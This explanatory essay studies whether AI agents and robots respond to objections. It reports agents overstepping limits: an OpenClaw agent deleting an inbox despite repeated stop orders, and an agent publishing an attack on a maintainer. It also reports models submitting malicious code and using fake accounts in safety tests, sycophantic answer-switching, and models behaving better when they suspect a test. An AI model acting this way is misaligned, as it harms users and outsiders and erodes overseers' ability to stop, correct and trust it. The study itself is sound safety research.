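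The snooker stays on in all three cases, so the nurse can't tell what went wrong. If the remark never reached the robot, it has not disregarded anyone, and its makers need to repair a microphone or a message queue. A robot that responds by putting the cups down lacks one part of normative competence, the ability to connect a reaction to the conduct that caused it. Only a robot that understands the objection and continues resembles a person who ignores one, and it could be right to continue if the home dropped the rule in the spring.

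A machine needs less judgement to handle an order to stop than other objections, because it can usually obey first and ask for the reason afterwards. If a nurse gives the order by mistake, the result is usually a short delay. Stopping can be harmful when, for example, a robot is halfway through lifting a resident out of a chair, but for most tasks stopping too readily does less damage than stopping too late.

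### Faces and voices

People often show that a robot has made a mistake without ordering it to do anything. In *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) examined 201 videos from five experiments. They separated technical failures from violations of social norms, in which the robot departed from the script people expect an interaction to follow. During both, people moved their heads a lot, made few gestures and often smiled, and some stopped moving when the error began. They talked more after a norm violation than during a technical failure.

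A robot that took a smile as approval would sometimes learn the opposite of what the person meant. People also smiled, nodded and shook their heads less when they were alone with the robot than when an experimenter or someone else was there, so some of these signals may be meant for the other people in the room. A robot that learned to read faces in a busy lounge could therefore do worse when it is alone with a resident in her bedroom.

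In the 2024 and 2025 ERR@HRI challenges, research teams were asked to detect when something went wrong in recordings of people interacting with robots. The 2024 recordings showed people doing exercises with a robot wellbeing coach. The 2025 recordings contained 16 hours of conversation with a robot that ran on a language model, and the organisers labelled separately whether the robot had made an error and whether the person seemed to want to correct it. The second label is closer to a signal of deviation, because people may not mind a robot's error and may want to correct a robot that is working as its makers intended.

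Accuracy figures for such detectors are easy to misread because most exchanges contain no error. Suppose the care-home robot errs in 5 of every 100 exchanges, and its detector catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other exchanges. It will catch 4 errors and raise 9.5 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its alarms will be right. Its overall accuracy will be 89.5%, lower than the 95% that a detector would score if it never raised an alarm.

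A robot could still make good use of an alarm that is right only a third of the time. It could ask, "Did I get that wrong?", which does little harm if the alarm is false. Undoing its last action every time somebody grimaced would annoy people.

### Traces in chat logs

A chatbot usually cannot see its users' faces, but users may show dissatisfaction in the conversation when they rephrase a question, complain or leave. Most of these signs are ambiguous. Someone may rephrase a question because the answer was bad or because a good answer helped them ask a better one, and they may leave because they are annoyed or because they have what they need.

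In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback of this kind in two large collections of real conversations and tried to train models on it. Training on what users had objected to, and not only on the fact that they were unhappy, improved answers to researchers' short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. The value of the feedback also depended heavily on the quality of the user's first request. A complaint that follows a muddled request may reflect problems with the request as much as with the answer.

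Outright complaints are easier to recognise. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents that had mishandled a task. On average across the kinds of failure, about 95% of the labels the model applied matched those of human annotators, though it missed about a third of the failures they found. But these users were describing the failure to strangers, so they included background that someone who types "no, not that" to an agent in the middle of a job leaves out.

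### The inbox case

In February 2026, an AI agent kept deleting Summer Yue's mail after she ordered it several times to stop, although a direct order to stop ought to be the easiest signal to detect. Fortune (2026) describes Yue as Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research.

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and connect to their email and other services. Yue's ran on a Mac mini, and she wrote to it from her phone. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had tried it on a test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it with small tasks. She then asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

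The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts, including screenshots of the exchange. At 6:00 in the evening she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03, in capitals, to stop. Meanwhile the agent ran one command after another, and noted beside one of them that it should "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut the program down by hand. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, when she asked the agent about it later, it apologised and recorded her instruction as a permanent rule.

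Accounts of the damage differ. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only that the agent attempted to delete mail.

Yue said the agent lost her instruction when the program shortened their conversation. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold both the conversation and everything the agent reads. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, when the window is nearly full, the program replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary and keeps recent messages unchanged. The test inbox had been small, but the real one was large enough to trigger this step. By Yue's account, the agent then still had the job of clearing old mail but no longer had the condition attached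 to it. An instruction saved in the program's memory file would have been kept, and the agent saved hers there afterwards.

This explains the first deletions well, but not why the agent ignored three orders in a row. Compaction preserves recent messages, and the orders were a few minutes old at most. Any of the three failures could have occurred at that point.

The orders may not have reached the model. As of July 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the program by default passes a new message to a busy agent only between steps, after any running command has finished. In two other settings, messages wait until the whole job is over. A setting called "interrupt" aborts the job instead, according to another part of OpenClaw's documentation. If Yue's agent was in a setting that made messages wait, her orders would have stayed in a queue while the agent emptied the inbox. The software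 may have worked differently in February, so the documentation is evidence of how an order can go unread but doesn't establish what happened to hers.

The agent may also have received an order and misapplied it. When "Do not do that" arrives between two steps, the agent has finished one command and is about to choose another, so "that" could refer to either. If the agent interpreted it as the search it had just run, it could try a different search to comply. Or it may have interpreted Yue's order correctly and continued anyway. A record of the model's input at each step would settle most of this, since it would show whether her orders were there when the model chose its next command.

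Commenters told Yue that a message containing only "stop" would have worked, because OpenClaw has a fixed rule for it. Release notes dated within days of the incident (OpenClaw, 2026) list new phrases that also halt the agent when sent alone. They include "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and "do not do that", two of the orders Yue had typed. The notes don't mention her, so the connection is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Her other order, to stop and not do anything, isn't listed.

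The rule has to be strict because people use the word "stop" for other purposes. An agent that halted at every message containing it would halt when someone asked it to stop a newsletter. But with strict matching, a person in a panic has to use the right words.

A rule like this protects the mail but reveals little about the agent, because the program halts whether or not the model understands that it has done something wrong. The rule resembles the watchdog timer on which Sarma models an agent's internal alarm, except that it sits outside the part of the system that decides what to do. An agent that always stops at the right phrase may be much safer than Yue's without being any better at responding to objections.

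### What people could stop in 695 incidents

Yue's case is one of 695 that Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected to find out how things go wrong between people and AI agents. They started from 3,754 records in two public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, the label "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", which left 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They then read the news reports behind each one and dropped 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure between the agent and the people around it.

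Two of the researchers described what went wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds until they had 12 types of failure. They also recorded how independently each system was working. In 453 incidents a person took part at each step, as with a chatbot, and in 242 the agent worked on its own between contacts with a person. The two researchers coded a fifth of the incidents separately and agreed well.

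Boundary violation was the most common type of incident that bears on stopping, with 261 cases. In these, an agent did more than the user thought they had delegated. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Another 81 incidents involved insufficient control, where users could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent. In one of these, an Alexa speaker started playing music at two in the morning in a man's empty flat in Germany. He could not silence it, and it stopped only when the police came in and unplugged it.

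Wang and colleagues count 42 cases of intervention or handoff failure, where somebody recognised the problem and tried to stop the system or hand over to a human, but failed. Yue's case is one of these. They list 60 cases under a separate heading because people could see the failure but had no real chance to act before it took effect. The coding agent at PocketOS erased the company's live database in about nine seconds. An incident can count under several headings.

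From these cases, Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as on its model. That setup includes how much the agent does between contacts with the user, whether it must ask before a serious step, and whether anyone can reverse the result. If Operator had only been able to report, the same request would have produced a list of eggs. They also found that people often could not stop an agent through the interface they used to instruct it. Users regained control through a second device, an administrator or, in the German case, the police.

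The inbox case fits this account well, and so does an incident at Amazon. A coding agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The rule was the right safeguard, but Amazon's settings let the agent count as one of the required people.

Other incidents fit this explanation less well. Of the 42 failed interventions, 25 involved systems in which a person took part at each step, including the companion chatbot Replika. Users reported that it continued its sexual advances after they told it to stop, and sometimes became more insistent. No queue held their messages back, and Wang and colleagues say that in such cases the objection did reach the system. When a chatbot receives a plain refusal and disregards it in its next reply, the fault more likely lies in the model, or in how its makers trained it, than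 in the settings.

The incidents involve different models doing different tasks, so they also can't show that the same model would fail differently under other settings. Most incidents with highly independent agents are recent, so comparing those agents with chatbots partly means comparing new systems with old ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this second problem. Their conclusion is plausible, and sometimes obviously right, but confirming it would take an experiment.

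The counts also aren't rates, because nobody knows how many tasks people gave to agents without incident. If journalists prefer to report funny failures, such as a runaway shopping agent, over dull ones, such as a misfiled invoice, the collections will overrepresent the funny ones. Companies rarely publish the failures they catch themselves. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had excluded, 23 qualified, which suggests that the search missed around 230 incidents, about a quarter of the relevant ones in the two collections. So although boundary violations make up 38% of the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, this doesn't show that they are more common in use than failed attempts to stop an agent.

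### Failures that nobody objects to

Mittal and colleagues' study comes closer to ordinary use, since people complain on Reddit about things that would never make the news. Their model searched posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight communities, some about coding and others about AI agents more broadly. It found 6,623 descriptions of failures, which were sorted into 23 categories. The largest category, at 15.4%, was continuing to run without making progress. Ignoring an explicit instruction made up 13.0%, going beyond the task 7.5%, and taking a serious step without asking 4.2%. One user's agent was still stuck in a loop after apologising 64 times and trying to stop itself 294 times.

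These percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks, and the researchers found them a poor guide to what people experience. They gave 73 frequent users of agents written examples of five categories each and asked whether the same thing had ever happened to them. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many people said they had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). People's unprompted memories were no better as a guide. Thirteen of 16 people said they had used an agent that flattered them or apologised too much, but nobody had mentioned this when asked to recall a failure.

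The same users rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Bypassing a security control and taking a major step without permission were among the failures they rated both serious and hard to notice. These are impressions from 14 to 17 people per category, many of whom were imagining the failure. Still, they suggest a limit to relying on objections, because people can only object to what they notice. Yue could object only because the agent reported each command to her phone. If she had been asleep, even an agent that would stop when she objected could have emptied the inbox.

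The users most often said that in future they would change the agent's instructions. Those who had experienced a failure were more likely to say this than those who had only imagined one, who more often thought of restricting the agent's permissions. Instructions are quick to write, but even a clear one can disappear, as Yue's did. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into the conversation does not block the agent from acting, because the agent weighs it as one request among others.

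### How often agents exceed their authority

To measure how often agents exceed their authority, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. Each task has an instruction, a test of whether the agent has completed it, and a list of actions that the instruction does not cover. In one task, the user asks the agent to work out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. An agent that posts on the forum from the user's account has exceeded its authority, even if it also finds the bug.

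The researchers left the forbidden actions technically possible to see what agents would do when nothing blocked them. A simulated user was available throughout to answer questions but never volunteered which actions were forbidden. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its memory), for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs.

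Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate in any combination, 10.5%, and GLM 5.3 had the highest, 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no overall difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). This may be partly because developers have worked hard on defending against planted instructions.

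Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That goes too far, because every task is based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and the researchers built in a temptation to overstep. The rate applies to difficult situations and could be much lower in ordinary work. The figure may also be an undercount, because it includes only the actions listed as forbidden for each task, and an agent might have taken other unauthorised actions.

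Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for model, harness, reasoning effort and task subject. It may still arise because agents tend to ask in tasks where the boundary is easier to see. But the simulated user refused any proposal that went too far, so asking probably prevented some oversteps.

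### Asking before acting

If asking helps, it matters whether agents ask when they should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. The models had to choose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that differed in one respect. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent is about to move a picture to the bin, where it can stay for 30 days, in one version, and to delete it permanently in the other.

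The models' decisions depended most on whether the user had requested the action. When the instruction asked for something narrower, such as reviewing a calendar instead of changing it, the share of trials in which a model chose to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. On this evidence, all ten models would have distinguished an instruction to suggest deletions from permission to make them.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as real tasks, with simulated tools and no proposed action to judge. All ten models paused to ask the user less often than their earlier judgements called for. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but asked the user anything in only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%.

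The two settings differ in several ways, so the results don't establish that the models know the rule and ignore it. A model judging a proposed action is given the action and a list of options that includes asking, whereas a model doing a task has to come up with the action itself, and nothing prompts it to consider permission. Some models may have found a safer way to do the task that needed no permission. The models' judgements were also inconsistent. How often one model chose to act varied by as much as 52.5 points across five equivalent formats of the same question. Pochampally's three human annotators agreed only moderately about when an agent should ask, so there was often no clear right answer.

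Most of the problems disappeared when the rules were explicit. Three of the models had to apply a written policy on when to act and when to ask, and they got between 97.3% and 100% right. The best model in the simulated workplaces of *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* scored only 70%. Pochampally's models probably did better because the cases were short and the policy was right next to the decision. In a long job, the rule may be thousands of words back, compete with the pressure to finish or, like Yue's, no longer be there.

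### The model or the system around it

Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether such failures come from the model or its surroundings, because it ran the same models in different harnesses. The model made more difference than the harness. Averaged over the other conditions, overstepping rates ranged from 15.4% to 23.7% across models, but only from 18.1% to 19.7% across harnesses. Individual models could vary more between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in 13.5% of runs in one harness and 18.9% in another.

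But every harness in that experiment made the same forbidden actions possible and kept the user equally easy to reach, so the experiment did not vary the settings that Wang and colleagues consider decisive. The simulated user also never interrupted, so the experiment tested whether agents stay within their authority, not whether they stop when told to. Both findings could be right, since the model may largely determine how often an agent oversteps while the settings determine whether anyone can do something about it.

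Wang and colleagues propose keeping the model and the task fixed, varying the settings, and checking each time whether the user could have seen the failure, stopped it and undone it. An experiment on stopping could also separate, within a single run, the delay before the order reaches the model from the model's delay in obeying it. The experimenters would record when the user sends the order, when it first appears in the text the model reads, and when the agent last does what the user objected to. Suppose an agent deletes ten emails every five seconds, the order waits in a queue for a minute, and the model deletes one more batch after reading it. The user loses ten emails because of the model and 120 because of the queue, and a better model with the same queue would not prevent the loss of those 120.

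In some runs, the experimenters should give the agent two jobs at once and have the user object to one, to see whether the agent drops the right one. In others, the word "stop" should appear in an email the agent is reading, since an agent that obeyed it would let any stranger halt its work. The experimenters would also need tasks that the agent can finish with a single command, as happened at PocketOS. No order to stop could have arrived in time there, and only a limit on the agent's permissions would have helped.

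If the deletions stopped as soon as the order reached the model, whatever the settings, the inbox case would be evidence mainly about how people connect machines, and only slightly about whether machines can respond to objections. If the deletions continued after that, the model would have received the objection and acted against it, as Replika apparently did. Only that result would count against the view that a machine can be responsible, and only for the models that produced it. For those who think people must answer for machines, the recorded times would mainly show whether to start with whoever configured the queue or whoever trained the model.

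## Does a machine respond to the reason behind an objection?

An agent that always stops when somebody objects may not recognise the reason for the objection. When the nurse says, "We don't do that before lunch," the care-home robot might switch the snooker off because she is right about the rule, or because it switches things off whenever a person sounds displeased. We can tell which only by seeing how the robot responds when somebody objects and is wrong.

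### What a fitting response can be

Stopping is one of at least eight things the robot could do, and each fits some objections and not others.

| Response | When it fits | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Carrying on could do harm and a pause costs little | The robot leaves a resident halfway out of her chair |
| Ask | The robot can't tell which act or rule the person means | It asks the nurse about something she has just explained |
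| Explain | The person wants to know how the mistake happened | It makes up a plausible cause |
| Justify | The robot had a good reason that the person doesn't know about | It defends the act only because the act was its own |
| Apologise | The robot did break a norm | It apologises for a breach that never happened |
| Repair | Somebody is worse off and the robot can put that right | It switches programmes again after everyone has settled down |
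| Change later conduct | The situation will come up again | It never touches the television again |
| Disagree politely | The objection is mistaken | It keeps arguing after the nurse has shown it the new rules |

People often confuse explaining with justifying. If the robot has brought a resident the wrong tablets, "I mixed up two trays" explains the mistake without defending it. If the tablets only looked wrong, "the doctor changed her prescription this morning" defends what the robot did. An apology goes well with the first answer but is unnecessary with the second.

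To choose among these eight responses, the robot has to check whether a breach occurred, whether it was responsible, and whether it can still undo the damage. A robot can learn to give any of the responses in a pleasant voice without making those checks.

### Giving in to good and bad objections

Suppose the care home tests a robot with 100 warranted objections and 100 unwarranted ones, and the robot gives in to 90 of the warranted ones and 85 of the unwarranted ones. (These figures are invented.) The robot was right to give in 90 times out of 175, or 51%, so its giving in is almost no evidence that it had broken a rule. It mostly placates people, which a manager who saw only the first figure would miss.

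A second robot gives in to 70 of 100 warranted objections and 10 of 100 unwarranted ones. It gives in less often than the first robot and wrongly resists 30 people, but when it does give in, it is right 87.5% of the time. The difference between the rates at which a robot gives in to warranted and unwarranted objections measures how well it discriminates between them. This difference is 5 percentage points for the first robot and 60 for the second. It would be zero for a robot that always or never gave in.

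Early research on sycophancy focused on unwarranted objections. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked AI assistants factual questions and then questioned their answers. One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. The researchers traced part of the problem to training, where human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Those assistants are long obsolete, but developers still use human ratings in training.

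*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed their answers to mathematics and medical questions when challenged. The models moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of all cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. The paper calls both changes sycophancy, though the term doesn't quite fit when a model has accepted a correct objection.

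Both shares are of all the challenges, so although good changes outnumber bad ones three to one, how well the models distinguished right answers from wrong ones depends on how many of the first answers were wrong. If half were wrong, the models gave up 87% of their wrong answers and 29% of their right ones, which is a respectable gap. If four in five were wrong, they gave up 54% of their wrong answers and 73% of their right ones, so they were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. A study of sycophancy should therefore always report two separate rates: good changes as a share of wrong first answers, and bad changes as a share of right ones.

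The form of the objection also mattered. Simple contradictions produced the most corrections, while objections with a citation were the most effective at making models abandon right answers. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes models respond to reasons, because adding a citation to a false claim only makes it look better supported.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) separates the effect of an argument from the effect of someone raising it. Models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when a user raised it in reply to their answer than when they judged the answer and the counterargument side by side. Casual feedback also swayed them more than formal critiques did, even when it gave no justification. An argument's merits don't depend on who makes it or when, so the models must have agreed partly because somebody objected.

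Disputes about norms usually lack the answer key that factual questions have. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by presenting the same moral conflict from each side. In 48% of cases, models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong. This contradiction shows, without an answer key, that the models were following the speaker. The models in all three of these studies are much less advanced than current ones, so the rates are out of date, but the designs would work on any model.

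A machine can also fail to distinguish between rules that deserve to be followed and rules that don't. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a study called *Blind Refusal*, in which users ask for help getting round rules, some of them unjust, absurd or illegitimate and others worthy of respect. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition, while Grok helped nearly everybody, including many people whose requests were obviously harmful. Neither GPT's nor Grok's responses depended much on whether the rule deserved to be followed. Gemini and Claude were better at telling the cases apart, though all the models leaned too far towards compliance.

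### What an apology commits a machine to

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Relations in Public* (1971), described an apology as splitting oneself into two parts, one that is guilty of the offence and another that stands apart from it and affirms the rule. People usually also take an apology as a promise to do better. If a carer apologised for changing the channel and did it again the next morning, the residents would conclude that she hadn't meant it.

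That undertaking is difficult for a language model to keep because, unless developers add some form of memory, every new conversation begins from the same trained model. Its apology can commit it to behaving differently only for the rest of the current conversation. An agent that can save notes can commit to more, as Yue's did when it recorded her instruction after the inbox incident. But it has to read the note at the right moment, and a copy of the same model in another care home won't have the note.

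When a robot apologizes, it could promise only what it can deliver. For example, it could tell the residents that it will leave the television alone for the rest of the morning, and that it has asked the manager to add the rule to its permanent instructions. "It won't happen again" sounds warmer, but perhaps only the manufacturer can keep that promise.

Experiments on robot apologies have mostly measured whether people trust the robot again. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), 319 people took part in a simulated office evacuation with a robot that had already made a mistake. The robot could restore trust by apologizing or promising to do better when it next asked people to follow it, but not by doing so immediately after the mistake.

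Trust is harder to repair after repeated mistakes. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, had 240 people work with a robot that kept making errors. After three errors, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. This is the reaction to expect if people treat an apology as a commitment, since each new error is evidence that the commitment was empty.

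Trust can also recover when it shouldn't. In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Rogers, Webber and Howard had people drive a friend to hospital in a simulator while a robot assistant falsely warned them about police ahead. The assistant then gave one of several responses, none of which fully restored trust. A bare "I'm sorry" that didn't admit to the lie did better than apologies that admitted it, perhaps because many people took the false warning for an honest error. A company that trained its robots to maximise trust after a mistake might therefore teach them to leave out the admission, even though it is the part of an apology that the person most needs.

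OpenAI has tried to train the admission separately from the answer. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 that answers and then writes a confession reporting whether it followed its instructions. The training scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a breach does not lower the answer's score. The training therefore gives the model no incentive to hide in the confession what it did to get a good score on the answer.

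In tests designed to induce misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on both how often it broke instructions and how often it then failed to confess. If it had broken them in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess about one breach in five. The rate of false confessions also matters, because a model that confessed every time would score 0% on this measure.

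A confession of this kind goes to the developer or operator, and the person the model wronged may never see it. It also does not commit the model to anything, and the training was meant to reveal misbehaviour rather than prevent it. It could still improve the model's other responses. An operator who knows that an agent deleted the wrong file can restore that file, and a truthful explanation depends on the same ability to report what happened.

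### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Shambaugh, a programmer who had turned down its code. It then apologised but left the attack online. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and several later posts. Poor AI-written contributions had been taking up so much of the maintainers' time that they had begun requiring new code to come with a human who could show that they understood it.

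The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, as Yue's did. According to Willison, it was responding to a minor request that the project had labelled a good first issue for newcomers. Shambaugh closed its submission as a matter of routine. The agent then researched him online and published a post of about 1,100 words, in which it accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom" and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed lessons it had learned, one of which was to fight back.

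The refusal was a warranted signal of deviation, since the submission broke the project's rule. The agent could have asked its operator to take over, or argued that maintainers should judge code on its merits. It did make that argument, which is reasonable, but in the middle of an attack on Shambaugh's motives. It never addressed the maintainers' reason for the rule, which was that bad submissions took up their time.

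People criticised the agent in the project's discussion thread, and it reported this to its operator. In an anonymous account that Shambaugh quotes, the operator says they replied only "you should act more professional". The agent apologised in the thread and in a new post. As far as Shambaugh knows, it attacked nobody else, so its conduct may have improved in that respect. But it did not take down the first post, which it had published itself, and it kept submitting code to other projects.

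So the agent apologised without making a fairly easy repair. It is hard to tell whether it had understood the criticism or was following its operator's advice to act more professionally. The file that defined its personality included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction not to let humans or other AIs intimidate it. An agent that applied such an instruction to every critic would be as bad at telling valid objections from invalid ones as a sycophantic agent.

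The case is also weak evidence about what AI agents do on their own. Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human posed as an agent. He worked out from the agent's public record that it was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, and this timing supports his view. But the operator's account is anonymous, and nobody can check it.

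In a later comment, the agent argued that a human subordinate can be corrected, retrained or dismissed, whereas it could "only operate within the parameters I was given". Shambaugh thinks the comment is confused and deserves little weight, but he agrees that people lack a way to correct such agents. He wrote his reply to MJ Rathbun in the thread mostly for future agents that might read the page, hoping they would learn how to contribute. If that works, his criticism will have taught the norm to a different agent from the one that broke it.

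### Knowing that an attack is wrong and doing it anyway

Lazar distinguishes two kinds of normative competence. Analytical normative competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and so to know which actions they support. Behavioural normative competence is a disposition to take those actions. Someone can have either without the other, like an ethics professor who treats colleagues badly or a kind person who can't explain why kindness matters. Lazar uses "normative competence" more broadly than Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, who mean the ability to learn from sanctions.

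Lazar reports that models beat people, including philosophers, at picking out the morally relevant features of short written cases. He admits that his group has mostly tested this analytical ability, and that alignment depends more on the ability to act on moral reasons. A model that can explain exactly why the nurse objected has shown that it could respond to her reason, but not that it will act on that reason when deciding what to do about the television.

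In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

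Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. The company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But during the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it had good grounds for thinking so, it made a factual mistake and might not have disregarded anyone.

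To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. They restarted the model just before the attack from a summary of its work. To this summary they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

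After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions in place. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

It is alarming that Mythos 5 attacked in three runs despite a direct prohibition, but it did not attack in the other 22. Sixteen pieces of information about why the attack would be wrong made no difference, while an order not to attack stopped most of the attacks. Mythos 5 seems to have responded far more to the order than to the reasons for it. A machine like that may be fairly easy to stop once somebody objects in plain words, but it would be dangerous wherever people assume that knowing the facts is enough to stop it.

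The model may have failed to act on the reasons because it didn't think about them while it worked. The share of attacking runs that contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people ranged from 11% to 57% across models. A long task doesn't raise the subject the way a direct question does.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes had been merely careless, some would have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the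 motive was to complete the task, though they have little direct evidence about how training produced this reasoning.

Fischer and Ravizza's account of reasons-responsiveness requires the process that leads to an action to be the one that recognises the reasons. If Mythos 5 recognises them only when a questioner brings them up, its good answers come from a different process from the one that produces its attacks. A person can also know better and act badly, but she usually still has that knowledge while she is acting, so her colleagues can appeal to it.

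In this experiment, every model except Opus 5.5 often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the six other models and Opus 5.5 were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three of the seven. All seven also started from the summary of Mythos 5's work, in which Mythos 5 had already decided to attack, and some might never have begun an attack themselves.

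A second experiment suggests the same. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models into 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model held back, the researchers also looked at the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
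| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or limits of the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or limits of the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or limits of the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or limits of the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or limits of the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked, but only Opus 5.5 usually gave a moral reason for not attacking. GPT-5.5 might well attack if it were easier to do so. A test that counted only attacks would rank the two models equally.

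Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, a thought that appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the change. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it understands the rules but could still harm people the rest of the time.

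Newer models are not always better. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's two earlier models. But in 89% of its runs in the second experiment, it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked because it knew nobody could be hurt, although the attacks were outside its instructions.

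### Declining for a different reason

A model can also refuse to overstep for a moral reason that isn't the one its operator had in mind. In the experiments in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), two copies of a model worked on a shared system, each with its own job. The system allowed each copy to interfere with the other's job, but neither had the authority to do so. The set-up often rewarded each copy for beating the other, and the one that was behind could gain by setting its rival back.

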